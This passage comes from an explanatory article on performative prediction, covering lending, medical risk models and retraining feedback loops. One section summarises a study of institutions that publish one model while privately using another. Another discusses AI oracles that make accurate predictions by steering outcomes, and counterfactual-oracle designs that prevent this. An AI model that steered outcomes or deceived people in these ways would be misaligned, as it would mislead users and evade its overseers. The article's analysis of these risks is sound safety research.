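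The company could instead judge each model against a constant forecast of the average default rate in the same world. Both forecasts would then score zero, because each is that constant forecast. This removes the reward for moving to 95% but gives the company no reason to move back.

### How minimising performative risk moves outcomes

The lending example has a jump and only two possible default rates. Tsoy, Kirev and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables*, analyse a smoother case. They consider a yes-or-no event with a probability of ½ + s when forecasts have no effect. After a forecast of ½ + θ, the probability is

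½ + αθ + (1 − |α|)s,

where α lies between −1 and 1. A positive α makes forecasts self-fulfilling, and a negative α makes them self-negating.

When s = 0.1, the event would happen 60% of the time if forecasts had no effect. This is the paper's baseline. A naive forecaster who repeats the past rate announces 60%. If α is positive, the event then happens 60% of the time, so the forecast is accurate and leaves the rate unchanged. The paper's formulas give the following results for a forecaster who minimises performative risk instead.

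| Forecaster | Forecast | Actual rate | Squared loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive, any positive α | 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| Minimises performative risk, α = 0.3 | 67.5% | 62.3% | 0.238 |
| Minimises performative risk, α = 0.45 | 100% | 78% | 0.220 |

With α = 0.45, the forecaster reduces the loss by about 8% and causes 18 more events per hundred cases. Once α reaches ½, the best forecast is 0% or 100% unless s is zero.

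But minimising performative risk doesn't always move outcomes further than naive forecasting does. With α = −0.3, the naive forecast of 60% lowers the rate to 54%, while the forecast with the lowest performative risk leaves it at 55.7%. If the owner evaluates a forecast before people have reacted to it, and cares about only one round, the best forecast is the current rate. The incentive to steer returns when the owner also counts later rounds. These results are exact for a simple model with one event and a linear response, so they explain the incentive but don't show how strong it is in practice.

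### Rewarding outcomes directly

If accuracy is the wrong objective, the model's owner can choose another one. Kim and Perdomo contrast squared loss, (ŷ − y)², where ŷ is the forecast, with the loss 1 − y, where y = 1 is a good outcome such as graduation. The loss 1 − y depends only on the outcome and is lower when the outcome is good. The framework also allows the loss y, which is lower when the outcome is bad. A model can be performatively optimal under any of these losses, so one has to know the loss to tell whether optimality is good for people.

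In the original framework, trying a different loss means training a new model. Kim and Perdomo avoid this by restricting the problem to "outcome performativity", in which a decision can affect a person's outcome but not their features. A function p*(x, ŷ) then gives the probability of the outcome for a person with features x after decision ŷ. It plays the same role as the function M of Mendler-Dünner and colleagues. With a good substitute for p*, the owner can calculate the best decision for each person under any loss without further training.

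They call such a substitute a performative omnipredictor. It needs to match p* only well enough that, for each loss in a chosen collection, it leads to decisions nearly as good as those of the best rule in a chosen class. They prove that one exists for any collection of bounded losses, even if the losses conflict with one another. Its complexity depends on the losses, the decision rules, the number of possible decisions and the permitted error, but not on how complicated p* is.

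For the bank with two self-consistent forecasts, the omnipredictor consists of two numbers: a 30% default rate after any forecast below 60%, and a 95% rate after any other. From these numbers the bank can calculate the consequences of different objectives:

- With squared loss, the best forecast is 95%.
- With a loss of 1 per default, every forecast below 60% is equally good, whether or not it is accurate.
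- With squared loss plus a penalty λ per default, the bank compares 0.21 + 0.30λ with 0.0475 + 0.95λ. The best forecast is 30% if λ is above 0.25, and 95% if λ is below it.

The bank can then see that it is choosing between objectives, which it could not learn from the accuracy of a single stable model. But Kim and Perdomo's learning algorithm requires data in which decisions were assigned uniformly at random. Charging the punitive rate to a random half of 1,000 applicants would cause about 325 more defaults than charging all of them the ordinary rate. Random assignment is easier to defend when a school has too little help for all its students. The method also excludes cases in which people change their features to get a better score, although it can handle some population changes with other causes.

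### Publishing one model and using another

The owner's objective is even harder to infer if the model people see is not the one that makes the decisions. *Strategically Deceptive Model Deployment in Performative Prediction* (Sanguino Bautiste, Kehrenberg and colleagues, 2026) considers an institution that discloses one model, θ_D, and privately uses another, θ_M. People respond to the disclosed model, so the institution's risk is Risk(θ_M, D(θ_D)).

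An honest institution uses the same model it publishes. Pairs of identical models are among the pairs it could choose, so the best pair can't have a higher risk than the performative optimum. If the loss is strongly convex and the optimum is not stable, the best pair has a strictly lower risk, because the institution could publish the optimum, wait for the data to shift, and privately refit its model to the new data.

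The paper applies this to a loan version of the biased coin. With the earlier values, μ = ε = 0.2, and published forecasts restricted to valid probabilities, the bank does best by announcing that everyone in the X = +1 group will default and that nobody in the other group will. This raises the default rate in the X = +1 group to 80%, which is what the bank privately forecasts. The bank's squared loss is 0.16, compared with 0.1833 at the honest optimum and 0.1875 at the stable point.

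The private model is perfectly calibrated and fits the data best, so an internal audit would find nothing wrong. An outsider with access to the outcomes would see that the published forecasts for this group were 20 points too high. The scheme also depends on borrowers reacting to the published forecast itself. If the damage comes from the interest rate, as in the usual lending example, the bank can't separate the model that changes the data from the one it uses.

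Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues also study institutions that fear being caught. They add a "deception cost" that grows with the distance between the two models, which keeps the models closer together and limits the institution's gain. They argue that this self-restraint does not protect users enough, who often cannot leave a lender or public service, and they call for regulation. Their evidence is theorems and simulations, including one of an airline that advertises some prices and charges others. This evidence shows that institutions can have an incentive to deceive, but not how many do.

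### Oracles and self-confirming predictions

Researchers in AI alignment, who study how to make AI systems pursue what people intend, have a related worry about "oracles". An oracle is an AI system that can affect the world only by answering questions. Even with that limit, an oracle rewarded for accuracy may do best by choosing an answer that makes itself true.

In one thought experiment from this field, a donor has written a cheque for £1,000,000 and asks the recipient to predict the amount. The donor then rewrites the cheque for £1 less than the prediction, with a minimum of £0. The only prediction that comes true is £0. If the donor instead adds £1 to the prediction, up to a limit of £2,000,000, the only correct prediction is £2,000,000. The accurate prediction therefore depends on the donor's trivial choice to subtract or add £1, not on the amount the donor originally meant to give.

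This extreme result requires the donor to change the gift by a full pound for every pound the prediction changes. If the donor instead moves only nine tenths of the way from £1,000,000 to the prediction and then subtracts £1, the correct prediction is £999,990, which is close to the original cheque. Few real donors would follow a prediction even that closely. A large effect is more plausible when a prediction makes people change their plans, as when the owners of a profitable company close it after hearing that an AI system predicts no profit next year.

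Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose a counterfactual oracle, which earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer. Occasionally, at random, a mechanism hides the answer from everyone. An automated judge waits for the outcome F and scores the hidden answer o with a proper scoring rule S. In all other cases the oracle gets no reward, and people read the answer after it has shut down. The reward is

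I × S(F, o),

where I is 1 if the answer is hidden and 0 otherwise. A hidden answer can't influence the outcome, so the oracle does best by giving the expected value of F in a world where nobody reads its answer.

The researchers tested this with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the prediction, each company made a fixed profit between 0 and 25. If people saw it, the company's profit was 70% of its fixed profit plus 60% of the prediction. For example, a company with a fixed profit of 6 and a published prediction of 6 made 7.8. During training, the network's error on hidden predictions fell to zero, but its error on published ones did not. A network trained to be accurate when its predictions were published would have predicted 10.5 for this company, and the company would have made 10.5. The experiment confirms that the reward has the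 intended effect when the researchers themselves specify how profits respond to predictions and the network cannot tamper with the judge.

The hidden answers provide a small but continuing sample of decisions made without the forecast, which a bank at a stable point lacks. The oracle learns from this sample, so its forecasts reproduce the outcome that would occur without them, whether good or bad. If loan officers charge the ordinary rate whenever the forecast is hidden, 30% of the applicants in the earlier example default. The oracle learns to forecast 30%, which also comes true when the bank reads it. If the officers would instead charge the punitive rate without a forecast, the oracle learns to forecast 95%.

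The design has several costs:

- The oracle learns only from hidden answers. If one answer in a hundred is hidden, it takes a hundred questions to get one lesson, and somebody has to make that one decision without help.
- Its answers can be wrong once people read them. This is deliberate, but it makes them harder to check.
- It can answer only questions that the automated judge can settle. To learn whether a treatment works, someone has to give the treatment even when the answer is hidden.
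- Users must not put the same question to a second oracle after the first one's answer has been hidden. Otherwise the first oracle may predict a world in which people have read the second one's answer.

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant that hides answers only in the "planning world", the model the system uses to work out its answer. People therefore always receive answers, but their quality depends on how well the planning world represents the real one. The paper also notes that when people ask about future risks, they want the prediction to be self-negating. A counterfactual oracle suits this purpose because it can warn of a disaster that the warning will prevent.

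Armstrong and O'Rourke's other proposal, a low-bandwidth oracle, can choose only from a short list of answers that people consider safe. This prevents elaborate manipulation, but it would not help the bank. A system that can answer only "30%" or "95%" can still choose the ruinous answer and be right. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against questions like this, where an answer can make an unlikely outcome likely.

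### When harm can stay hidden

An owner who monitors only a model's accuracy can miss harm the model causes if people respond strongly enough to the model, the harm doesn't count against it in the owner's comparisons, and nobody observes similar people who aren't exposed to it. The harm is easier to detect when any of these conditions fails.

The damage is limited when the data respond only weakly to the model. If average welfare changes at most K times as fast as the data, and the distribution map is ε-sensitive, then replacing one model with another at a distance d changes average welfare by at most Kεd. By the convergence theorem, a weak enough response also leaves only one stable forecast, which rules out examples like the one with default rates of 30% and 95%.

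The one stable forecast can still do harm, as in the coin example, where ε is only 0.2 and the stable model causes five extra defaults per hundred. Even a smaller effect can add up, since two extra defaults per hundred among ten million borrowers make 200,000. The model's owner also has to know that the response is weak, and cannot learn this from the data of a single stable model. Sometimes it is obvious from how people use the forecasts. If a bank calculates scores but never looks at them, the scores don't affect its borrowers.

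Harm is harder to overlook when the owner records it and pays for it. A lender with a 95% default rate will look for a cause, whereas it may never hear about borrowers who go without medicine to repay. But recording the harm isn't always enough, since the lender may blame the defaults on the applicants' character. Adding the harm to the loss isn't enough either if the lender compares candidate models only on existing loans, where the harm is the same for all of them. The lender has to compare models on the data that each of them produces. With a penalty of more than 0.25 per default, head office would then choose the northern branches' forecast.

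The most direct safeguard is to observe similar people whom the model doesn't affect. The bank can withhold forecasts at random, or compare its borrowers with those of a competitor that charges a similar group the ordinary rate. The pre-deployment record may be enough if defaults jump from 30% to 95% within a month of deployment and nothing else has changed, but not if they rise slowly over ten years. Such comparisons reveal only the harms that someone measures, and borrowers and regulators won't learn of those harms if the bank keeps the results to itself. A regulator could instead try to measure how far a platform can move its users, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call performative power. A platform with very little of this power can do little harm by steering, even if its objective is bad.

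## A medical model that does harm and stays accurate

A model can lower survival while its AUC rises if doctors withhold treatment from patients with a poor forecast, as van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) prove in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*. They use theorems and numerical experiments, but no patient data.

They study models that estimate a patient's chance of some health outcome, such as surviving for a year. Medical protocols often base treatment on whether such a forecast passes a threshold. Doctors may give cholesterol-lowering drugs to patients whose predicted risk of a heart attack is high. If a treatment is scarce or hard to bear, they may instead reserve it for patients with a good forecast, as with ventilators in a pandemic. The Manchester score for small cell lung cancer is similarly meant to spare patients with a poor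 forecast an aggressive treatment that doctors expect to be futile.

### What "self-fulfilling" and "harmful" mean here

The formal model is deliberately small. Patients differ in one feature with two values, such as slow or fast tumour growth. The treatment and the outcome are also yes-or-no. The prediction model gives each of the two groups a forecast, and doctors treat a group only if its forecast is above a threshold. The main results also assume that:

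- before deployment, doctors treated either everyone or no one;
- after deployment, they treat one group and not the other;
- the mix of patients stays the same.

Deployment therefore changes the treatment of exactly one group.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC after deployment is at least as high as before. Unlike Merton's, this definition concerns how well the model ranks patients, not whether a particular forecast comes true. A model that changes nothing also counts as self-fulfilling.

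A model is called harmful here if one group has a worse average outcome than it had under the old policy. The other group's outcomes don't change, so a harmful model also lowers the average for all patients. Only the treatment changes in this setting, so the pre-deployment record also shows what would have happened without the model. The harm is therefore the same whether it is measured against past outcomes or against outcomes without the model.

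### Radiotherapy for the wrong patients

Their main example is a medical centre that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, and experts advise the centre to use it less. The centre decides to give it only to the patients with the longest expected survival, assuming the treatment is worth the side effects for them. Researchers then use the centre's records to build a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate.

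Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they get the lower forecast and lose radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, according to research from 1966 that the paper cites. In the example, radiotherapy does nothing for slow-growing tumours, so the centre treats only the patients who don't benefit.

The survival rates in this example are invented, because the paper gives none. Half of the patients have slow-growing tumours, and 60% of them survive for six months with or without radiotherapy. The other half have fast-growing tumours, and 40% of them survive for six months with radiotherapy and 20% without it. The model learns from records in which everyone had radiotherapy, so it forecasts 60% survival for slow-growing tumours and 40% for fast-growing ones. The centre gives radiotherapy only to patients whose forecast is above 50%.

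With only two groups, the AUC is the average of two shares: the share of survivors who had the higher forecast and the share of those who died who had the lower one. Before deployment, 50 of every 100 patients survive, and 30 of these 50 have slow-growing tumours. Of the 50 who die, 30 have fast-growing tumours. Both shares are 60%, so the AUC is 0.60. After deployment, 40 patients survive, of whom 30 (75%) have slow-growing tumours. Of the 60 who die, 40 (67%) have fast-growing tumours, so the AUC rises to 0.71.

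| | Forecast, slow / fast | Survival, slow / fast | Survival, all patients | AUC | Squared loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone treated (old policy) | 60% / 40% | 60% / 40% | 50% | 0.60 | 0.24 |
| Model in use, only slow treated | 60% / 40% | 60% / 20% | 40% | 0.71 | 0.22 |
| Same policy, model retrained once | 60% / 20% | 60% / 20% | 40% | 0.71 | 0.20 |
| Only fast treated (never tried) | 60% / 40% | 60% / 40% | 50% | 0.60 | 0.24 |

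The model causes ten more deaths per hundred patients, and both its AUC and its squared loss improve. The bottom row shows that if the centre had treated only the fast-growing tumours, it would have halved its use of radiotherapy without losing a patient, but the model's accuracy would have stayed the same.

The centre could not have used its own records to foresee the harm. Every patient in them received radiotherapy, so the records are consistent with any survival rate for untreated fast-growing tumours. Testing the model on another hospital's records would not help if that hospital also gave every patient radiotherapy. Van Amsterdam and colleagues stress that a model's good performance on historical data, including data from elsewhere, doesn't guarantee that acting on its predictions will help patients.

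### After one round of retraining

The paper considers a single deployment with no retraining. In practice, a hospital may well retrain its model, and the paper notes that many proposals for monitoring medical AI recommend updating models whose performance changes.

Suppose the centre does this once, using data from the first deployment. The new model forecasts 60% for slow-growing tumours and 20% for fast-growing ones. The centre continues to treat only the slow-growing tumours, and the forecasts match the outcomes exactly. Retraining again returns the same model, so the model is performatively stable.

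The retrained model is also performatively optimal if the threshold stays at 50%. To get fast-growing tumours treated, a model would have to forecast more than 50% survival for them. Only 40% of these patients would then survive, so the squared loss for this group would be at least 0.25, compared with 0.16 for the accurate forecast of 20%. Selecting the model with the lowest performative risk would therefore still result in withholding the treatment.

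The 40% survival rate now appears only in the old records. In the new ones, every patient with a slow-growing tumour had radiotherapy and no patient with a fast-growing tumour did. The new records would look the same if radiotherapy were useless against fast-growing tumours. A doctor who consulted them would see that patients with fast-growing tumours had a very poor prognosis, and might take this as confirmation that treating such patients is futile.

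Retraining can also make the harm harder to undo. Suppose the centre later lowers its threshold to 30%. With the original model, which forecasts 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, it would start treating them again, and 40% would survive. The retrained model forecasts 20%, so the centre would still withhold the treatment. Both models are calibrated and stable at this threshold, and the centre uses the worse one only because it retrained on data from a period when it withheld the treatment.

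### Why the old policy decides the verdict

The AUC can also rise when a model helps patients. Suppose a second hospital has a different therapy that it used to give to no one. Without the therapy, 40% of patients with slow-growing tumours and 20% of those with fast-growing tumours survived. The hospital built a model from these records, set a threshold of 30% and began to treat patients with slow-growing tumours, 60% of whom now survive. Overall survival has risen from 30% to 40%, and the AUC from 0.62 to 0.71.

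The two hospitals now have identical data. At both, patients with slow-growing tumours get treatment and 60% survive, while patients with fast-growing tumours get none and 20% survive. The AUC rose at both hospitals, yet one model causes ten extra deaths per hundred patients and the other prevents ten. An auditor could tell which model is which by asking whom each hospital treated before it had a model.

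Van Amsterdam and colleagues generalise this in a table of eight cases, arranged here in four rows.

| Outcome predicted, and who gets treatment | Old policy | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good outcome (survival); patients likely to have it | Treat everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Good outcome (survival); patients likely to have it | Treat no one | Benefit | Harm |
| Bad outcome (heart attack); patients likely to have it | Treat everyone | Benefit | Harm |
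| Bad outcome (heart attack); patients likely to have it | Treat no one | Harm | Benefit |

Each result depends on which group's treatment changed. The AUC rises if the outcome becomes more common in the group with the higher forecast or less common in the group with the lower forecast.

- Survival, everyone treated before: patients with poor forecasts lose the treatment. A higher AUC means that fewer of them survive.
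- Survival, no one treated before: patients with good forecasts gain the treatment. A higher AUC means that more of them survive.
- Heart attacks, everyone treated before: low-risk patients lose the treatment. A higher AUC means that they have even fewer heart attacks, so the treatment had been harming them.
- Heart attacks, no one treated before: high-risk patients gain the treatment. A higher AUC means that they have more heart attacks, so the treatment harms them.

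If the AUC falls, the same reasoning gives the opposite verdict.

Most treatments in use help patients on average, because regulators generally require trials that show this. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a treatment helps both groups, a survival model that decides who receives it will always be self-fulfilling, whether or not the model was accurate on the old data. Under the same assumption, a model that predicts heart attacks will never be self-fulfilling. The analyst therefore learns nothing new from whether the AUC rises or falls, and whether the model does harm depends entirely on the old policy.

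### A good model whose accuracy falls

The heart-attack case with no previous treatment is probably the more familiar use of risk scores, and in this case successful treatment lowers the AUC. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that half of patients are at high risk and half at low risk, and that 40% of the first group and 10% of the second have a heart attack when untreated. A model identifies the high-risk group, doctors prescribe them a drug, and their rate falls to 20%. Heart attacks among all patients fall from 25% to 15%, but the AUC falls from 0.70 to 0.60 because the groups' risks are now closer.

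A hospital that required an AUC of at least 0.65 would withdraw this model and so cause ten more heart attacks per hundred patients. Van Amsterdam and colleagues call such a model "beneficial self-defeating". They don't claim that every fall in the AUC is a good sign, since the AUC can also fall because a model generalises poorly to new patients.

### Calibrated before and after

In the radiotherapy example, the original model forecasts 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, but 20% of them survive after deployment. Unlike the AUC, a calibration check would detect this gap, but according to the paper, researchers assess calibration much less often than discrimination.

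The paper proves a general result. Suppose a model is calibrated on the old data, so its forecast for each group equals the group's outcome rate under the old policy. If it is also calibrated after deployment, its forecasts equal the new rates too, so the old and new rates must be the same. This is possible only if, for each group, doctors did not change the treatment or the treatment has no effect on the outcome. The paper concludes that a model that stays calibrated is useless for deciding on treatment.

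The theorem doesn't apply to the retrained radiotherapy model, which is calibrated after deployment but was never calibrated on the old data. The theorem also doesn't conflict with Perdomo's proof that calibrated forecasts are always achievable, because his algorithms keep adjusting their forecasts to the outcomes.

"Useless" is too strong, because the theorem covers only the outcome that the model predicts. If the centre had withdrawn radiotherapy from patients with slow-growing tumours, six-month survival would have stayed at 60% and 40%, and the model would have remained calibrated. Half the patients would have avoided the side effects, which was the centre's original aim. The theorem also covers only group averages, in which benefits to some patients can offset harm to others.

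Hospitals can use the same reasoning to measure harm. The original model's forecasts summarize the pre-deployment record, so the gap between forecast and outcome in each group is the change since the old policy. Here the gap is 20 percentage points for half of the patients, or ten extra deaths per hundred patients overall. Unlike a change in the AUC, the gap shows both the size and the direction of the change in outcomes. Retraining removes the gap without removing the harm, so a hospital that retrains should keep the original model and continue comparing its forecasts with outcomes. Like any comparison with the pre-deployment record, this one will mislead if anything else that affects outcomes has changed.

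### How far the results reach

To see whether harmful self-fulfilling models require extreme conditions, van Amsterdam and colleagues calculated outcomes for a grid of invented settings. The preprint by van Amsterdam and colleagues (2023) gives the details. The log odds of the outcome were

η = −0.5 + βₓx + βₜt + βₓₜxt,

where x is the patient's group and t is 1 for treated patients and 0 for others. (Log odds of −0.5 correspond to a probability of 38%.) The coefficients βₓ and βₜ set the effects of the group and the treatment, and βₓₜ lets the treatment work better in one group than in the other. The odds ratios ranged from 1.1 to 2.5 for the group and from 1/2.5 to 2.5 for the other two coefficients. One group made up either 20% or 50% of the patients. The researchers ran each combination with both old policies and with the outcome counted as good or as bad, which gave about 4,600 usable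 settings.

All the results agreed with the table of eight cases. Harmful self-fulfilling models appeared even when the treatment's effect was moderate and similar in both groups, and they still appeared after the researchers excluded treatments that don't help on average. In some settings the AUC rose by more than 0.1.

The theorem on self-fulfilling models covers treatments that push the outcome in the same direction for both groups. The grid also contained 764 settings in which the treatment raised the chance of the outcome in one group and lowered it in the other. Of these, 244 seem to have been self-fulfilling. (The preprint's table of counts appears to have two column headings swapped, since as printed it contradicts the theorem.)

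These experiments show that the problem doesn't depend on unusual numbers. They can't be used to estimate how common it is in hospitals, because the researchers chose the grid rather than basing it on real treatments.

The assumption about the old policy is the most restrictive in practice. Even without a model, doctors use their own judgement and rarely treat everyone or no one. Suppose they used to treat a random half of each group, and treatment raises survival from 40% to 60% in the group with the better prognosis and from 20% to 40% in the other. If they now treat only the first group, its survival rises from 50% to 60%, while the other group's falls from 30% to 20%. The AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71, but overall survival stays at 40%. The table can't be used to judge this case because treatment has changed in both groups.

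The paper leaves such mixed policies to future work, along with features that have more than two values and policies that don't use a threshold. It also points out that a model might harm a subgroup defined by something the model does not record. It recommends its table only for judging a model after a hospital has deployed it without a proper evaluation.

For new models they recommend randomised trials in which only some caregivers have access to the model. They also advise researchers who want to improve treatment to predict a patient's outcome with and without it, instead of the outcome under whatever policy doctors used in the past. This requires either large trials with detailed patient data or records of everything that affects both the treatment and the outcome.

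### What regulators ask manufacturers to monitor

Van Amsterdam and colleagues criticise regulators in the United States and Europe for concentrating on predictive performance. They cite two sets of guiding principles from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), one from 2021 on good machine learning practice and one from 2023 on planned changes to models. They read both as mainly concerned with accuracy, although both mention monitoring for safety after deployment. They say that a European Medicines Agency (EMA) reflection paper on AI in the development and use of medicines also recommends monitoring only predictive performance. They prefer to track patients' outcomes and changes in treatment as well, but warn that before-and-after comparisons can be biased.

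The FDA has since issued more detailed guidance on "predetermined change control plans", in which a manufacturer describes in advance how it will update a model. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those updates without a new application each time, provided the device remains safe and effective, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. The National Law Review dates the first version of this non-binding guidance to December 2024 and the final one to 18 August 2025. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) tells manufacturers that a plan can bring improved models to market considerably sooner if they specify and validate the changes beforehand and carry them out exactly as planned.

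These plans also include performance requirements. In the radiotherapy example, the retrained model has the same AUC as the original on current data, a lower squared loss and perfect calibration, so the update would pass if the requirements concerned only accuracy. The condition that the device remain safe and effective would give grounds for stopping the update, but someone would first have to notice the deaths.

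A broader draft, the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), covers the whole life of a device. It advises manufacturers to look for changes in performance, in the data the device receives and in the context of its use. The causes it lists include new patient populations, disease patterns and other shifts in the data, but not the device's own effect on treatment. For prognostic tools that support decisions, the FDA suggests survival, calibration and discrimination analysis "among other methods". Van Amsterdam and colleagues find calibration and discrimination insufficient.

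Other parts of the draft come closer to what they want. The draft recommends that some manufacturers test whether doctors perform at least as well with the device as without it, which provides a comparison with practice without the model. In medical imaging, where such studies are standard, researchers can compare a doctor's reading of a scan with the patient's true condition. But a survival forecast's effect on patients depends on what doctors do next. The draft also allows for studies of clinical outcomes.

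Monitoring after deployment is less certain. The FDA generally does not require a monitoring plan for devices cleared through its 510(k) process, which covers devices substantially equivalent to existing ones. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions, but a cancer death that the model accurately predicted may not look like a case to report. The guidance is also still a draft. On 1 October 2026 the agency made finishing it a priority for the next twelve months, as Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*.

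The FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025), open until 1 December of that year, also asked manufacturers, hospitals and the public how they measure the performance of medical AI in practice. In the document, which is explicitly not guidance, the agency acknowledges that developers test many devices mainly on old data or fixed benchmarks, which aren't designed to predict how a device will behave in a changing hospital. It attributes falling performance to "drift", meaning changes in clinical practice, patients or data. The agency asks how to use clinical outcomes when updating models and how doctors' use of a device affects its performance. It doesn't ask directly how the device affects treatment or outcomes, though respondents could have raised this under a general question about measures of safety and effectiveness.

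In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, about devices that generate content such as text, with comments due by 19 October. According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), the agency is considering whether to accept more uncertainty about a device's benefits and risks before approval and rely more on monitoring afterwards. If that monitoring measured only accuracy, a device could enter the market with its effect on patients unknown and keep scoring well even if it harmed them.

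The European Union's AI Act of 2024 explicitly addresses feedback in its rules for high-risk systems, which the EU is phasing in. Article 15 requires developers of systems that continue to learn after deployment to reduce the risk that biased outputs influence the data the systems later receive. This requirement would fit the retraining step in the radiotherapy example better than the FDA's account of drift does. But most of the harm in that example comes from a forecast that was unbiased when the centre first used it, and the patients lose their treatment before any retraining.

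Article 72 of the Act requires providers to collect data on a high-risk system's performance throughout its lifetime. The Act defines performance as the system's ability to achieve its intended purpose, so how well a system performs depends heavily on how the provider words that purpose. The retrained radiotherapy model performs very well if its purpose is to predict six-month survival, but it fails completely if its purpose is to help doctors choose the patients who will benefit from radiotherapy.

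## Simulations of models retrained on data they have changed

Researchers who build a simulation write the rules by which treatment changes outcomes, so they know how patients would have fared without the model, unlike a hospital that has used one for years. They can simulate the same patients with and without the model, over many rounds of retraining, and measure how far the hospital's monitoring data differ from the results without the model.

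### When treatment removes the warning

Lenert, Matheny and Walsh pointed out in *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…* (2019) that successful treatment can make a useful model look less accurate, as in the heart-attack example. A hospital that then refits the model to recent patients can do more damage than one that leaves it alone.

Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, explain why with a parable about influenza:

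1. In a population that has never had the vaccine, a risk score is high and prompts widespread vaccination.
2. Few people then catch influenza, although their risk without the vaccine has not changed.
3. Analysts refit the score to these data, and it now rates the same people as safe.
4. Vaccination stops and the disease returns.

They also give a formula for a group of patients who have a 50% risk of a bad outcome if nobody intervenes. The higher the score, the more doctors reduce a modifiable risk factor, such as the dose of a drug, and the outcome is very sensitive to that factor. Each year brings new patients of the same kind, and each new score equals the previous year's event rate. Working through the formula gives these figures:

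| Year | Score in use | Event rate with the score | Event rate without any score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 3.8% | 50% |
| 2 | 3.8% | 42.7% | 50% |
| 3 | 42.7% | 5.5% | 50% |
| 4 | 5.5% | 39.4% | 50% |
| Much later, in alternate years | 33% or 9% | 9% or 33% | 50% |

Monitoring would detect a failure every year, since the score is far too high in one year and far too low in the next. The usual remedy is to refit the score, but this causes the next failure. If the hospital had kept its first score, the event rate would have stayed at 3.8%, but the hospital would have given about twice as much treatment as in the later years of retraining. The swings also make treatment less effective. In those later years, 21% of patients have the bad outcome on average, and spreading the same total amount of treatment evenly would reduce this to 18%.

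Liley and colleagues prove that if higher scores lead to more treatment and treatment lowers the risk, then with repeated retraining the score for each kind of patient eventually either settles at a single stable value or alternates between two values. It cannot settle if, near the stable value, raising the score by one point lowers the risk by more than one point. In the example, the stable value is 19.4%, and one extra point lowers the risk by about 1.05 points, just enough to keep the score from settling.

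A hospital that happened to start at 19.4% would see every forecast come true, and its records would not show that treatment was preventing about 31 events per hundred patients. A stable score that hides a benefit is dangerous too, because a manager who mistook 19.4% for the patients' risk without treatment might decide that they needed less of it.

### A better model that looks worse

Retraining can also mislead a hospital about which kind of model to use. Liley and colleagues simulated patients with two risk factors, one of which doctors could change. The first model was a crude score that sorted all patients into two groups, with forecasts of 73% and 20% in one run. The second was a logistic regression, which had the right form to describe the patients' risk without intervention.

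The crude score's average error was 12.4 percentage points on data from patients whom no score had affected, and the regression's was 5.6. But when the researchers fitted the regression to data from patients treated according to the crude score, its average error was 19.7 points. A hospital that compared each model's error in its own period would wrongly conclude that the regression was the worse method, and might return to the crude score. The researchers recommend fitting both kinds of model to data from the same period before blaming the new method.

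Even when the scores converge, treatment based on them may not go to the right people. In another example, half of the patients have a 27% risk and half have a 73% risk. With the stable scores, 42.8% of all patients have the bad outcome. Giving the same total amount of treatment only to the high-risk half lowers this to 42.3%. Retraining therefore does not always find the best policy, though the difference here is small compared with the fall from 50% that either policy achieves.

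### Simulated deployment on hospital records

*Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models* (Vaid, Sawant and colleagues, October 2023) uses real hospital records, rather than invented patients, to simulate what would happen once doctors acted on predictions of death and acute kidney injury. The data covered 130,000 critical care admissions at Mount Sinai in New York and Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston, according to OR Manager's *Study evaluates the effectiveness of predictive AI in healthcare settings, identifies shortcomings* (2023).

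I.M. Matters' *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) describes a study of three situations: retraining a model after its first use, building a new model after another has been in use, and using two models at the same time. The study found that models could impair both their own later performance and that of other models.

The damage included lower specificity, the share of patients without the outcome whom the model correctly does not flag. The influenza parable suggests how this happens. Successful treatment turns some of the sickest patients into survivors, so the refitted model underestimates the danger of their warning signs. The hospital then has to lower its alarm threshold to catch the same share of deaths as before, which flags more patients who were never in danger. Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*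 warns of false alarms, unnecessary tests and higher costs.

The problem also arises without retraining, when a hospital adds a second model. If a hospital builds a model of death risk after introducing a kidney model, it will train the new model on patients whose treatment the kidney warnings have changed, and the team building it may not know this. Vaid therefore recommends that hospitals keep track of every patient whom a prediction has affected. He also thinks that the findings apply to predictive models in general, and that any carelessly deployed model can eventually make itself useless. These claims go well beyond the evidence, which comes from a simulation of two kinds of prediction in intensive care. The simulation used real patient records, but the researchers had to assume what effect acting on the predictions would have.

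### What to predict instead

Lenert and colleagues proposed that developers model treatments together with outcomes and that hospitals monitor models closely after deployment. Sperrin, Jenkins and colleagues (2019), in *Explicit causal reasoning is needed to prevent prognostic models being victims of their own success*, agreed about the problem but thought that adding treatments to the model was not enough. Doctors often start a treatment because a patient is getting worse, and the treatment then changes the patient's later measurements. Ordinary regression cannot properly separate these two influences.

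Sperrin and colleagues argue that a model used for warnings should answer a causal question, namely what a patient's risk would be if nobody intervened. In the table above, that risk is 50% every year, however successful the treatment is, so the warning does not disappear. They accept the need for monitoring, but point out that hospitals that update models in occasional batches may not notice a decline until long after it began.

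The causal answer is harder to obtain than an ordinary forecast. Liley and colleagues suggest three ways to get the necessary data:

- Hospitals can record patients' condition again after treatment, which shows what the doctors changed.
- They can specify exactly what doctors should do at each score, so that analysts know the treatment. This may bring the system under stricter medical-device rules.
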